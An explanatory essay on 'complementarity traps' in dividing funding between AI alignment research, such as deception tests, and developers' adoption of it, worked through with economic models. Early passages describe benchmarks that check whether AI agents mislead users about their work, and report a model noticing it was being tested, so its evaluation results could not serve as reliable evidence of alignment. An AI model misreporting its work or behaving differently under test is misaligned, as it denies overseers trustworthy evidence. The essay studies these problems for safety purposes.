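# Complementarity traps in dividing effort between alignment research and its adoption

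## Two kinds of work that need each other

A safety technique for AI systems does good only if it works and developers use it. Inventing techniques and getting them adopted are separate jobs, and anyone who funds both must decide how to divide the money. A complementarity trap is a division that no single small change would improve, even though changing both activities together would improve it greatly.

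A funder might have one grant left and two applications to choose between. One team wants to build a better test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The other wants to get AI developers to run such tests before they release a model, and to act on the results.

Deception tests already exist, and at least three new ones appeared in October 2026. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) does a job, and an independent auditor then compares the agent's report with the record of what it did. An agent counts as honest if it fails and admits the failure, but not if it materially misleads the user. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) has 720 items on software work, half in Chinese and half in English, and varies whether the model works under neutral conditions, with a reward on offer or under pressure. *DecepEval* (2026) puts agents into fictional professional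 settings. There is still a real case for a better test, because models have begun to notice when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not serve as reliable evidence of alignment.

There is also a real case for the other application. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks (standardised tests with a scoring rule). The builders often did not know whether anybody used their work. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face (a public repository for AI models and data) and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any developer ran it. Participants in industry relied on internal safety evaluations for consequential decisions, drawing on adversarial testing,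 user logs and user feedback. Five interviews are limited evidence, the benchmarks concerned matters like bias, toxicity and mental health, and a developer that ignores a public test may have a good private one. Still, people who build a new deception benchmark could plausibly be left not knowing whether any developer uses it.

### What adoption consists of

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It produces training methods that change how a model behaves, evaluations that measure its behaviour, such as the deception tests, and tools that monitor it while it works. Adoption here means that AI developers use a safety technique or test in real training and release decisions, and act on its results. A developer that runs a deception test but releases the model on the planned day regardless of the score has not adopted the test.

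Before a developer gets that far, somebody on the staff has to know that the test exists, and engineers have to fit it into the way they already build and check models. The auditor in *AgentDecept*, for instance, needs an ordered record of the user's request, the model's reports, the tool results and the effects of each action, as well as a second run of the same task without the pressure. A developer whose logs lack any of these records has to change its logging first. The extra runs use computing time, and the checking may delay a release. Both are part of what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

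Last, the result has to be able to change a decision, and it can only do so predictably if the developer has settled beforehand what counts as a bad result. On this point the public record is weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in older dangerous industries. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for laying down how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check, and most used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development. In other words, the companies mostly have a procedure for deciding and no stated line at which the decision must go one way. (These are scores for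 documents. A company may do better or worse in practice than on paper.)

Safety cases are in the same half-finished state. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Several leading developers refer to safety cases in their policies, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their adoption as limited and inconsistent, and experts still dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI. As this dispute suggests, adoption is sometimes slow because the tool is not good enough yet, rather than for lack of will.

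### Marginal value, complements and substitutes

The funder will naturally ask which grant would add more. Economists call this the marginal value of an activity, meaning the extra good that one more unit of it does while everything else stays the same. It can differ greatly from the average value. *EA Concept*, an introductory page from the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good), illustrates this with water. Water keeps people alive, so its average value is enormous, but one more gallon is worth very little to somebody with a working tap. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, gives a numerical example. If 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value in a field and the next person would add 5, that person should be guided by the 5, even though the average stays close to 10.

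The marginal value of one thing often depends on what else is available. A camping stove and a gas canister are each worth little without the other. They are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A bicycle and a bus pass for the same commute are substitutes, since having one makes the other worth less.

In *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) define two activities as complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other. This definition goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. It is broader than the one textbooks often use, which depends on whether people buy less of one good when the price of another rises, because it does not require prices. It also does not require quantities that vary smoothly, only that "more" and "less" have a meaning, so it applies even to a single grant that a funder either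 makes or does not make.

The test for two such grants uses four numbers. The numbers below are invented and represent units of harm averted compared with making neither grant.

| | No adoption grant | Adoption grant |
|---|---|---|
| **No research grant** | 0 (neither) | 3 (adoption only) |
| **Research grant** | 2 (research only) | 20 (both) |

Adoption alone is worth something here because developers could take up the tests that already exist. Research alone is worth something because a developer or two might pick up the new test unprompted. To see whether the activities are complements, compare what research adds in each column. Without the adoption grant it adds 2. With it, research adds 20 − 3 = 17. In general, writing *v* for the value of each outcome, the two are complements if

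$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{adoption only}) > v(\text{research only}) - v(\text{neither}).$$

The left side minus the right side is the interaction effect, the effect of doing two things together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the table, it is 20 − 2 − 3 = 15. If it is negative, the activities are substitutes. For example, two deception tests that catch mostly the same lies might be worth 12 each but only 15 together, so their interaction effect would be 15 − 12 − 12 = −9. If it is zero, the value of each activity doesn't depend on the other.

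The relation is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. Along the rows, adoption work adds 3 without the new test and 18 with it, so the difference is again 15. If research makes adoption more valuable, then adoption must also make research more valuable.

One activity may have to come before the other. In *Supermodularity*, lecture notes for an MIT game theory course, Yildiz distinguishes complementarity in payoffs, which the table measures, from complementarity in constraints, where doing one thing makes the other possible. A developer can run a test only after someone has written it, whereas a researcher can finish a test even if nobody ever runs it. This may be partly why research looks like the real work and adoption like something that can wait, though the payoffs don't support that ranking.

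### Why the next-best grant is usually the right one

Marginal thinking is still very good advice in most situations, though it fails in some.

Suppose two unrelated programmes compete for four grants of equal size. Successive grants to a malaria programme would add 10, 6 and 3 units of good, and successive grants to a literacy programme would add 8, 5 and 1. A funder who always makes the grant that adds the most will choose 10, 8, 6 and then 5, for a total of 29. Three grants to malaria and one to literacy would give 27, and the reverse would give 24. Choosing one grant at a time gives the highest total here because each programme has diminishing returns. Its best grant comes first, so the funder can collect the four largest gains without ever making a poor grant to reach a better one.

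Operations researchers have long known this. *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis* (Fox, 1966) gives step-by-step schemes for dividing a single budget that produce "undominated" allocations, meaning that no other allocation does more good without costing more. The rule is also easy to follow, because a funder needs to know only what the next grant would do in each place, not the value of every possible division of the budget.

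Charity evaluators use the same reasoning. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, looks at what additional donations would achieve rather than what past ones achieved on average. Effective altruists also tend to favour neglected problems, because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest gains.

All of this depends on two conditions. Returns within each programme must fall as money goes in, and what a grant achieves in one programme must not depend on what happens in the other. Malaria nets and reading lessons come close enough to meeting both. A deception test and the work of getting developers to use it do not, because the return on each depends on the other. Neglect then becomes an ambiguous sign of how much good another person would do. If few people work on adoption because others have overlooked it, the next person will do a lot of good. But if the available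 tests are too weak to be worth adopting, the next person will achieve little until somebody improves them.

### The trap

If each grant in the invented table could do 5 units of good elsewhere, a funder who judges the two applications separately will reject both, because research alone does 2 units and adoption alone does 3. The same applications come back next year with the same values, and the funder rejects them again. Yet funding both would do 20 units of good, compared with 10 if the money went elsewhere. Each comparison is correct, but the funder makes the worse choice because one-at-a-time evaluation (judging each activity by changing it alone while the other stays where it is) leaves out the case where both grants go ahead.

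Complementarity alone does not produce this result. If the money could do only 1 unit of good elsewhere, the funder would make the adoption grant for its 3 units. Research would then be worth 17 units, so the funder would make that grant too. Whether the funder gets trapped depends on costs and the shape of the returns as well as on the interaction effect.

"Complementarity trap" is not a standard term. It combines two older ideas from economics. The first is complementary investments. Milgrom and Roberts describe the trap without naming it, as a situation where each change makes things worse on its own but all the changes together make things better. They used this to explain why companies outside Japan that copied single features of Japanese business so often had disappointing results, while some that adopted many features at about the same time did well. Their account of Japan is an interpretation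 rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic of complementary changes does not depend on it. The second idea is coordination failure, a stable outcome that is worse for everyone than another stable outcome and persists because each party expects the others not to act. Coordination failure matters when different funders control the money for research and the money for adoption.

Whether AI safety is in such a position is an open question. In May 2026 more than 100 people from AI developers, government institutes and universities met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Their joint statement is mostly a list of research still to do. Even so, they held that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to adopt the best practices and faced more accountability when they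 did not. They wanted standards and policy to bring developers' practices up to the best known methods. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but many of the experts are professional researchers, who have little reason to play down the need for more research.

Whether research or adoption is lacking depends on the problem. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the Singapore group considered the science comparatively mature and saw the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Stelling and colleagues found a similar split within company policies. They calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance (risk officers, audits, board committees), against a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, against a median of 17%. They suggest that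 governance may have an adoption problem, since banks and nuclear plants worked out the practices long ago, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, since the methods may not exist yet.

The funder's deception test falls between these two. A developer could start running an existing test tomorrow, but it is much less clear what the developer should do after a bad result. Deceptive behaviour most obviously points to the danger of loss of control, and the median company scored 6% on measures against that danger. In their policies, the companies mostly described research they still meant to do.

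## How one-step-at-a-time allocation goes wrong

Suppose one funder controls all the money for the deception test and spends *R* units on research and *A* units on adoption. The simplest way to make each depend on the other is to multiply them, so that the value of an allocation is

$$V = R \times A.$$

One more unit of research then adds *A* units of value, one more unit of adoption adds *R*, and either activity is worthless without the other. A funder who considers only the next unit still does well in this case.

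Suppose the funder has 10 units and has put 9 into research and 1 into adoption, for a value of 9 × 1 = 9. The marginal value of research is 1 and that of adoption is 9, so the funder moves a unit from research to adoption, and the value rises to 8 × 2 = 16. The marginal values are now 2 and 8, so the funder keeps moving units, and the value rises through 21 and 24 to 25. At 5 and 5 the marginal values are equal and the funder stops. This is the best division of the 10 units, and the funder found it without ever considering two changes at once. The method works from any starting split, even 10 and 0. Complementarity helps, because the scarcer an activity is, the more the next unit of it adds.

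### Causes that multiply

*When causes multiply* (D_M_x, 2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out the general version. Effective altruists usually add up the good done by different causes, in which case all the money should go to whichever cause does the most good per dollar. D_M_x argued that the effects of many causes multiply instead, and that a funder should then divide money between them in proportion to their output elasticities. A cause's output elasticity is the percentage by which the total rises when that cause's input rises by 1%.

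The rule follows from setting the two marginal values equal. If

$$V = R^{\alpha}A^{\beta},$$

the exponents α and β are the elasticities. One more unit of research adds about α*V*/*R* and one more unit of adoption about β*V*/*A*, and these match when *R*/*A* = α/β. With equal exponents the best split is half and half. If one elasticity is 1 and the other 0.1, the first activity should get ten times as much money. D_M_x's examples include a pair very like research and adoption, namely better methods for institutional decision-making and the willingness of institutions to use them.

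The post builds on Sam Bankman-Fried's *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* (2015), which describes a video game where a fighter's strength is damage multiplied by health. A player has $100 to spend on $1 swords, which each add 5 damage, and $1 shields, which each add 20 health. The best purchase is 50 of each, and the player should still spend $50 on each if swords cost ten times as much. But past spending matters, so a player who already owns $100 worth of swords should spend the next $100 on shields.

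This last point changes the advice for a small funder. If other people have spent 900 units on research and 100 on adoption, a newcomer with 10 units gets 905 × 105 = 95,025 by splitting them and 900 × 110 = 99,000 by putting everything into adoption. The newcomer can't shift the overall ratio by much, so it does best by backing the single best option, as under the old rule. D_M_x conceded this. In the comments, Carl Shulman went further, arguing that cutting the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement but would barely raise the value of malaria nets. He thought that diminishing returns within each cause mattered far more than multiplication between causes, and that national governments' willingness to use better methods would be much harder to change than the methods themselves. But he agreed that multiplication matters where a small group can change the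 quantities substantially, for instance among a few actors in one field. AI safety may be such a field, since Stelling and colleagues had only twelve companies' policies to score.

Neither post describes a trap. Both describe a best split that a funder can reach by ordinary marginal thinking.

### Where small steps stop working

One-step-at-a-time allocation does go wrong under the same formula when the funder starts with *R* = 0 and *A* = 0, because both marginal values are zero. A first unit of research alone adds nothing because nobody would use the result, and a first unit of adoption alone adds nothing because there is no research to use. But one unit of each would add 1, and five of each would add 25.

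Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate this with a farmer who wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field. Each lump takes two people to lift. The farmer sees that the first worker would move nothing, concludes that the next would move nothing either, and never hires anybody. They call her mistake "myopic marginalism", which means predicting the return on the next dollar from the return on the last.

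However, starting with neither research nor adoption is a special case. Once one unit of research exists, the first unit of adoption is worth something, and the funder can make progress one step at a time from there. AI safety as a whole is past this stage, since tests exist and some developers run some of them. A particular technique may still be at this stage if nobody has built it and no developer has asked for it.

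A funder can also get stuck further up if the two activities must come in fixed proportions. Suppose every new test needs its own team at a developer to install it and read the results, so that

$$V = \min(R, A),$$

the smaller of the two amounts. At 4 and 4 the value is 4. A fifth test with no team adds nothing, a fifth team with no test adds nothing, and one of each adds 1. If the funder has two units left and judges them separately, both stay in the bank. From an unbalanced position such as 7 and 3 there is no such difficulty, because another unit of adoption plainly adds 1. The funder gets stuck only where the amounts match, which is also where everything looks in order.

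One-step-at-a-time allocation causes the most trouble when adoption spending does nothing until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a funder has 10 units to divide between research and adoption, and the value is research spending times the chance that developers use the result. That chance is 0.1 if adoption gets less than 6 units and 0.9 otherwise.

| Research | Adoption | Chance of use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
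| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

When the whole budget goes to research, the value is 1.0. Moving one unit to adoption lowers it to 0.9, and moving half the budget lowers it to 0.5, but moving six units raises it to 3.6. So a cautious funder who tries a small adoption programme correctly measures a loss but wrongly concludes that the budget should stay in research.

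Partial adoption could well bring little benefit. A developer might do most of the work of adopting a test, rebuilding its logging and paying for the extra runs, but the test won't change any decisions if the developer has never settled what counts as a bad result.

The trap is also rather fragile, because it requires early adoption work to achieve almost nothing. The first unit of adoption takes away a tenth of the research, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of use from 0.1 to just over 0.111. If the chance rose a little with every unit, reaching slightly more than 0.2 after five, each step could be an improvement and the funder would reach the threshold without foresight. Whether a half-finished adoption effort gets a few more developers to run the test, or none, is a factual question that somebody could check.

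### A threshold nobody can see

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi examines lumps of this kind in politics, where a law passes or fails and money that falls just short may achieve nothing. He argues that effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns and so go for the "low-hanging fruit", the cheap and easy gains. They might therefore miss an option with increasing returns, even if it were the best one available. He does not claim that such an option exists, and admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find.

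Broi also raises a point against his own argument. Funders rarely know where a threshold lies, so beforehand they have to consider expected returns, which can diminish even when actual returns come all at once.

The model supports him. Suppose the funder thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 10. Each unit of adoption then raises the expected chance of use by 0.08. With everything in research the expected value is still 1.0, but moving one unit to adoption now raises it to 9 × 0.18 = 1.62, and further moves raise it to a peak of 2.52, with 6 units in research and 4 in adoption. The funder's uncertainty about the threshold removes the trap. The first move raises the expected value as long as there is more than about a 1.4% chance that one unit is enough to reach the threshold.

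But a funder who knows a little more can be trapped again. If the threshold must be at 5, 6 or 7 units, the first four units still look like pure loss. The funder also needs grounds for the probabilities, and Côté and Steuwer doubt that there usually are any. Footbinding in China lasted about a thousand years and collapsed within a generation once enough families gave it up, but a campaigner against another harmful custom can learn very little from this about how many families would be enough there. Côté and Steuwer contrast such customs with a water treatment plant, which does nothing until somebody has paid for the whole building and then cleans roughly the same amount of water for every extra day it runs. An engineer can estimate the cost of the building, so a funder can treat it as one large purchase.

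Adopting a safety test involves some of each. The cost of new logging and computing time is like the cost of the building. The amount of outside pressure or internal support needed before managers will delay a release over a bad score is much more like the custom.

### When the small-step test is enough

A standard result in optimisation is that when a value function is smooth and jointly concave, an allocation is the best overall if changing any single variable cannot improve it. If the function lacks either property, such an allocation might not be the best.

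A smooth function has no kinks or jumps. If changing either activity alone doesn't help at some point on a smooth function, the function doesn't slope upwards there in any direction, including those that change both activities at once. It can still curve upwards, as *R* × *A* does from zero when both amounts rise together. A function is jointly concave if the value of the average of any two allocations is at least as high as the average of their values. Such a function never curves upwards, so if it has no upward slope in any direction at some point, no other point is higher.

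The function min(*R*, *A*) is concave but has a kink wherever *R* = *A*. The lumpy function has a jump and two peaks, at (10, 0) and (4, 6). The product *R* × *A* is smooth but not jointly concave, since the allocations (0, 0) and (2, 2) have an average value of 2, while their midpoint, (1, 1), has a value of 1. The funder with 10 units had no trouble with the product only because the total was fixed. With *A* = 10 − *R*, the value becomes *R*(10 − *R*), which is smooth and has a single peak.

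How strong must complementarity be to cause a trap when everything is smooth? Suppose the net value is

$$V = kRA - R^2 - A^2,$$

where the squared terms stand for the rising cost of each activity and *k* for the strength of the interaction. Start from zero with *k* = 3. One unit of research alone loses 1, one unit of adoption alone loses 1, and one of each gains 3 − 2 = 1. With *k* = 1 the joint change loses 1 as well, and the funder is right to do nothing. The switch comes at *k* = 2, beyond which the function is no longer concave. Complementarity makes a trap here when it is stronger than the tendency of each activity to become less worthwhile on its own.

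Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion about companies. They observe that if enough activities complement one another strongly enough, the value function cannot be concave, and a company can sit on a local peak well below the highest one. One of their examples is a pair of employment policies at large Japanese firms, which recruited almost entirely from schools and universities and guaranteed jobs to their permanent staff. Because no other large firm would hire a worker in mid-career, losing a job would have been disastrous, so the guarantee was very valuable. The lack of mid-career hiring also meant that a firm offering the guarantee did not lose its best people to rivals while the weakest stayed.

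A firm elsewhere with neither policy risks keeping the staff nobody else wants if it adopts the guarantee alone. Even if its managers know what the better pattern looks like, they may fail to reach it, because performance can be much worse than at the start until every piece is in place. Milgrom and Roberts point out that managers tend to reconsider at this stage and may abandon the reform. In the lumpy model, a funder halfway through the move from 10 and 0 to 4 and 6 has likewise lost almost a third of the original value and gained nothing in return.

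### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists also use "complement" in a sense that has to do with how easily one thing can stand in for another. They often write it with the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES function, here with equal weights:

$$V = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the best ratio of *R* to *A* changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0 the function becomes min(*R*, *A*), and the best ratio is the same at any relative price. At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of *R* × *A*, which ranks allocations exactly as the product does. As σ grows without limit, the function approaches a plain average, and the funder buys only whichever is cheaper.

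An even split of 10 units has a value of 5 under every version, so we can easily compare how much value an uneven split loses under each.

| Elasticity of substitution | Value at 9 and 1 | Share of the value at 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Many economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1, but Milgrom and Roberts call them complements if their cross-effect, or interaction effect, is positive. When σ = 2, four units of research alone are worth 1, four units of adoption alone are worth 1, and four of each are worth 4, so the interaction effect is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Research and adoption are therefore complements by Milgrom and Roberts's definition, even though the elasticity classes them as substitutes. The cross-effect in this function is positive at every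 finite σ. Below, "complement" means that the cross-effect is positive.

The elasticity measures how much value a funder loses with an unbalanced budget, while the cross-effect shows whether the value of one grant depends on the other. Neither is enough to establish a trap, because this CES function is jointly concave whatever σ is. With this function, a funder can get trapped only at the kinks of min(*R*, *A*), or at zero when σ is 1 or less. The product *R* × *A*, however, fails the concavity test because doubling both activities quadruples the value.

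### Counting the same good twice

Complementary activities also make it easy to claim too much credit. In the product model, when research and adoption are both at 5, the value is 25. If research stopped, all 25 units would be lost, so the research team can truthfully report that 25 units depend on its work. The adoption team can truthfully report the same, which brings the total claimed to 50.

This does harm when somebody adds up the claims. Suppose funding each programme means forgoing 15 units of good elsewhere. Each looks worth funding because it appears to add 25 units, but a funder who starts both gives up 30 units to gain 25. If the research is already finished and paid for, however, 25 is the correct figure for adoption, because that is how much adoption would add.

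The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit so that the shares sum to the real total. It gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. If research comes first, it adds nothing and adoption then adds 25. If adoption comes first, the contributions are reversed. Each gets the average, 12.5. Côté and Steuwer use the same reasoning to give each farmer half of a lifted lump. The rule also handles unequal partners. In the table of two grants above, research alone did 2 units of good, adoption alone did 3 and both together did 20. Research therefore gets the average of 2 and 17, which is 9.5, and adoption gets 10.5.

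Computing a Shapley value requires knowing what every possible combination would have achieved, and Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators seldom know this where thresholds are involved. The Shapley value also divides credit for what has already happened, so it can mislead a funder who uses it to decide what to do next. In the product model, with 9 units of research and 1 of adoption, it credits each with 4.5, although the next unit would add nine times as much in adoption as in research.

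Companies run into the same difficulty when they pay each division for its own results. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (Siggelkow, 2002) formally models firms whose managers misjudge how their activities interact. It finds that these mistakes do more harm when the activities are complements than when they are substitutes, and that rewarding divisions separately is more advisable when their products are substitutes.

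### The neglectedness formula

A widely used method for comparing causes has a related weakness. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, breaks the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\ \text{solved}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{solved}}{\%\ \text{more resources}} \times \frac{\%\ \text{more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

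The formula's three factors stand for a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The formula is algebraically valid because the middle terms cancel. The last factor is 100 divided by the resources already going to the problem.

The trouble starts when someone treats importance and tractability as fixed features of a problem and lets only neglectedness vary. Marginal value is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the money already spent, so returns are logarithmic. Every doubling of spending achieves the same amount, whether it takes a field from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. That may be a fair guess for a large, mixed field we know little about, but it cannot describe returns that depend on reaching a threshold.

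The forum post *Against neglectedness* raises two relevant objections. If nobody has worked on a problem yet, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula breaks down. The formula also fits badly when nearly all the benefit comes with the last piece of work, as with a vaccine or the elimination of a disease. The post calls these "clustered value" problems and argues that the average value of the whole effort is a better guide to them than the value of the next step.

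In the lumpy model, the formula makes adoption look most attractive when spending on it is zero, even though the first five units are wasted. The formula also understates the value of research. Once adoption spending passes the threshold, the marginal value of research jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. A funder who assumed logarithmic returns and saw research spending fall from 10 units to 4 would expect it to rise only to 0.25, because the formula leaves out adoption.

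One repair, proposed in *formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, is to treat the money already spent as a position on the tractability curve instead of a separate multiplier, so that the curve can take any shape. For research and adoption, though, the curve would have to become a surface, with a height for each combination of research effort and adoption effort. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested something close to this, that effective resources might equal the square root of funding times the square root of talent. One more skilled person would then be worth more in a field with more funding relative to talent.

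### Hidden zeros

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The Hidden Zero Problem*, break down the marginal value of a donation differently, as the product of three factors: the good done per unit of a charity's activity, the activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar donated. If any factor is zero, the donation does no good, even if the charity ranks at the top on the other two. They are especially concerned about the last factor. A charity's budget might not grow at all when one person gives, for example because a large donor would have filled the gap anyway.

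A research grant has a similar chain. Money pays for finished tests, developers may or may not use them, and that use may or may not avert harm. An expert panel that scores proposals for scientific quality will learn a lot about the tests but almost nothing about whether developers will use them. In the product model, if *R* = 9 and *A* = 0, another unit of excellent research adds no value.

A single donor who cannot change anything else should respond to a zero by giving elsewhere. But when activities are complementary, the zero may be there only because the other activity is missing. One unit of adoption would turn the 9 idle units of research into 9 units of value. So it makes sense to ask why a factor is zero before giving up on the whole chain.

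### What a funder can do about it

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the joint change as well as the separate ones. With two grants, that means estimating all four outcomes and comparing "both" with the best use of the same money elsewhere. The number of estimates grows quickly with more activities, since ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations. But according to Milgrom and Roberts, a funder can test whether a whole group of activities are complements by checking them two at a time with the others held fixed, and ten activities make only 45 pairs. The funder can then reserve full joint estimates for the pairs that interact strongly. Siggelkow likewise concluded that firms should spend more on learning about interactions among complements than among substitutes.

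It helps if one person can make both changes. Milgrom and Roberts write that "centrally directed change may be important for altering systems" with strong and widespread complementarities (quoted in *Complementaries in the Age of the App*, a 2012 blog post on software businesses).

A lump calls for testing large changes instead. In the lumpy model, every pilot of one to five units fails, and only a trial of six shows what adoption can do. Broi notes that a funder who always picks the best immediate option has no reason to save, whereas a funder facing a threshold may do better to save until there is enough money to cross it. Because of the dip in the middle, early results will look bad even if the plan is sound, which is a reason to decide in advance how long to persist.

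Small steps also look bad when the plan is hopeless, which makes it dangerous to advise a larger commitment. Anybody with a failing programme can say that it would work at ten times the size. Côté and Steuwer, who want effective altruists to take lumpy projects more seriously, cite an estimate that up to 75% of the social programmes that researchers tested had no measurable benefit. They answer that a measuring method that always misses one kind of success cannot show that the other kind is better. That is true, but it gives a funder no reason to believe in any particular threshold. Evidence for a threshold has to come from elsewhere, such as an engineer's estimate of what a developer must build before it can run the test at all, or the experience of another company that carried out the whole plan.

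The funder should re-estimate the marginal values after a move of any size. In the product model, with 9 units in research and 1 in adoption, the marginal value of research was 1 and that of adoption was 9, a difference of 8. A funder who assumed that this difference was permanent would expect to gain 72 by moving all 9 units of research money into adoption, but would end up with 0 × 10 = 0.

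## When research and adoption have different funders

So far we have assumed that a single funder controls both budgets. Often, though, one foundation pays for research while another foundation, or an AI company's safety department, pays for adoption. Each then has to guess what the other will do.

Suppose each funder can pay 3 units to act. If both act, developers use a test that works, and each funder gains 10. If only one acts, neither gains anything. The research funder's result comes first in each cell.

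| | Adoption funder acts | Adoption funder holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Research funder acts** | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| **Research funder holds back** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If the adoption funder acts, the research funder gets 7 by acting and 0 by holding back, so it acts. If the adoption funder holds back, the research funder would lose 3 by acting, so it holds back too. The adoption funder faces the same choice. Both funders acting, for 7 each, and both holding back, for 0 each, are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither funder can do better by changing only its own decision.

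Whether the funders both act or both hold back depends on what each expects the other to do. If the research funder thinks the adoption funder will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 10*p* − 3 on average and holding back is worth 0, so acting is better if *p* is above 30%. Two funders who each put the chance at 25% will both hold back, which will confirm their pessimism.

This failure can happen even when the funders' aims don't conflict. Both prefer 7 each to 0 each, and neither can gain by leaving the other to pay. Suppose they have exactly the same goal, so that both care about the same 10 units of averted harm and count each other's spending as a cost. Each then gets 4 if both act, −3 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The threshold is still 30%, because neither funder's decision changes what the other spends.

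### Strategic complements

Actions are strategic complements if a player's best response is to do more when others do more. Cooper and John (1988) used this idea in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* to connect several theories of unemployment that had looked unrelated. In their general game, identical players each choose a level of effort. The game has positive spillovers if more effort by the others raises a player's payoff, and strategic complementarity if it raises the return on that player's own next unit of effort.

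There can be several equilibria in which all players make the same effort only if there is strategic complementarity, but complementarity isn't enough. At some level of effort, a player's best response must also rise at least one for one with the effort of the others. If players always benefit from each other's effort, they all prefer the equilibrium with the most effort, but even that is too little because each player ignores the benefit to others.

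The smooth example from the single-funder case shows the one-for-one condition at work. The value there was *kRA*, with costs of *R*² and *A*². If separate funders now bear the two costs and both care about the whole of *kRA*, the research funder's best response is

$$R = \tfrac{k}{2}A.$$

With *k* = 3, the research funder responds to 2 units of adoption with 3 units of research, the adoption funder responds with 4.5, and spending rises until one of them runs out of money. With *k* = 1, the research funder responds to 2 units with 1, the adoption funder responds with 0.5, and spending dwindles to nothing. The switch comes at *k* = 2, as it did for the single funder. When *k* = 3, a trap at zero is easy to escape, because a small grant from either side starts the rise in spending. The all-or-nothing cost of 3 in the two-funder game makes the trap much harder to escape.

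Complementarity also matters where there is no trap. Suppose *k* = 1 and a donor's gift leads the research funder to spend 1 unit more at any given level of adoption. The adoption funder responds by spending more, which leads the research funder to spend more again, and their combined spending ends up 2 units higher. Cooper and John call this a multiplier and show that in their game it appears exactly when there is strategic complementarity.

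### The big push

Development economists call the same problem the "big push". Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, considered how a region where about a quarter of the population was wholly or partly idle on the land could industrialise after the war. He imagined a shoe factory that hires 20,000 of these people. If they spent all their wages on shoes, the factory would have most of the customers it needed, but they buy other things. If a million workers went into a range of industries making the goods that workers buy, they would be one another's customers. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore wanted planners to treat the region's new industry "like one huge firm or trust", so that the trust's own profits would include the benefits one factory gives another.

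*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) formalized this in several models, the first of which has no trap. In that model, one firm in each industry can pay a fixed cost to switch from craft production to mass production. Switching helps other firms only through the profits it earns, which the firm's owners spend. A firm that loses money by switching therefore makes everyone poorer and leaves the next firm with fewer customers.

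For example, suppose each industry has 100 units of labour, each paid 1, and a factory doubles output per worker but takes 60 units of labour to set up. A single factory earns 100 from sales but spends 50 on production and 60 on setup, so it loses 10. If every industry builds a factory, each loses 20. Coordinating to build factories would therefore make things worse, even though each firm's profit depends on what the others do.

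The second model adds one assumption, that factories have to pay extra to attract workers. Suppose factory wages are 1.5 and setting up takes only 20 units of labour. A single factory then sells 100, pays 75 for production and 30 for setting up, and loses 5. But if every industry builds one, the remaining 80 units of labour produce 160, wages come to 150, and each factory makes a profit of 10. There are two equilibria because even a factory that loses money pays higher wages, which its workers spend on other firms' goods. With these numbers, the trap exists only if setting up takes between about 17 and 25 units of labour. Below that range a firm would go ahead alone, and above it even a joint push loses money.

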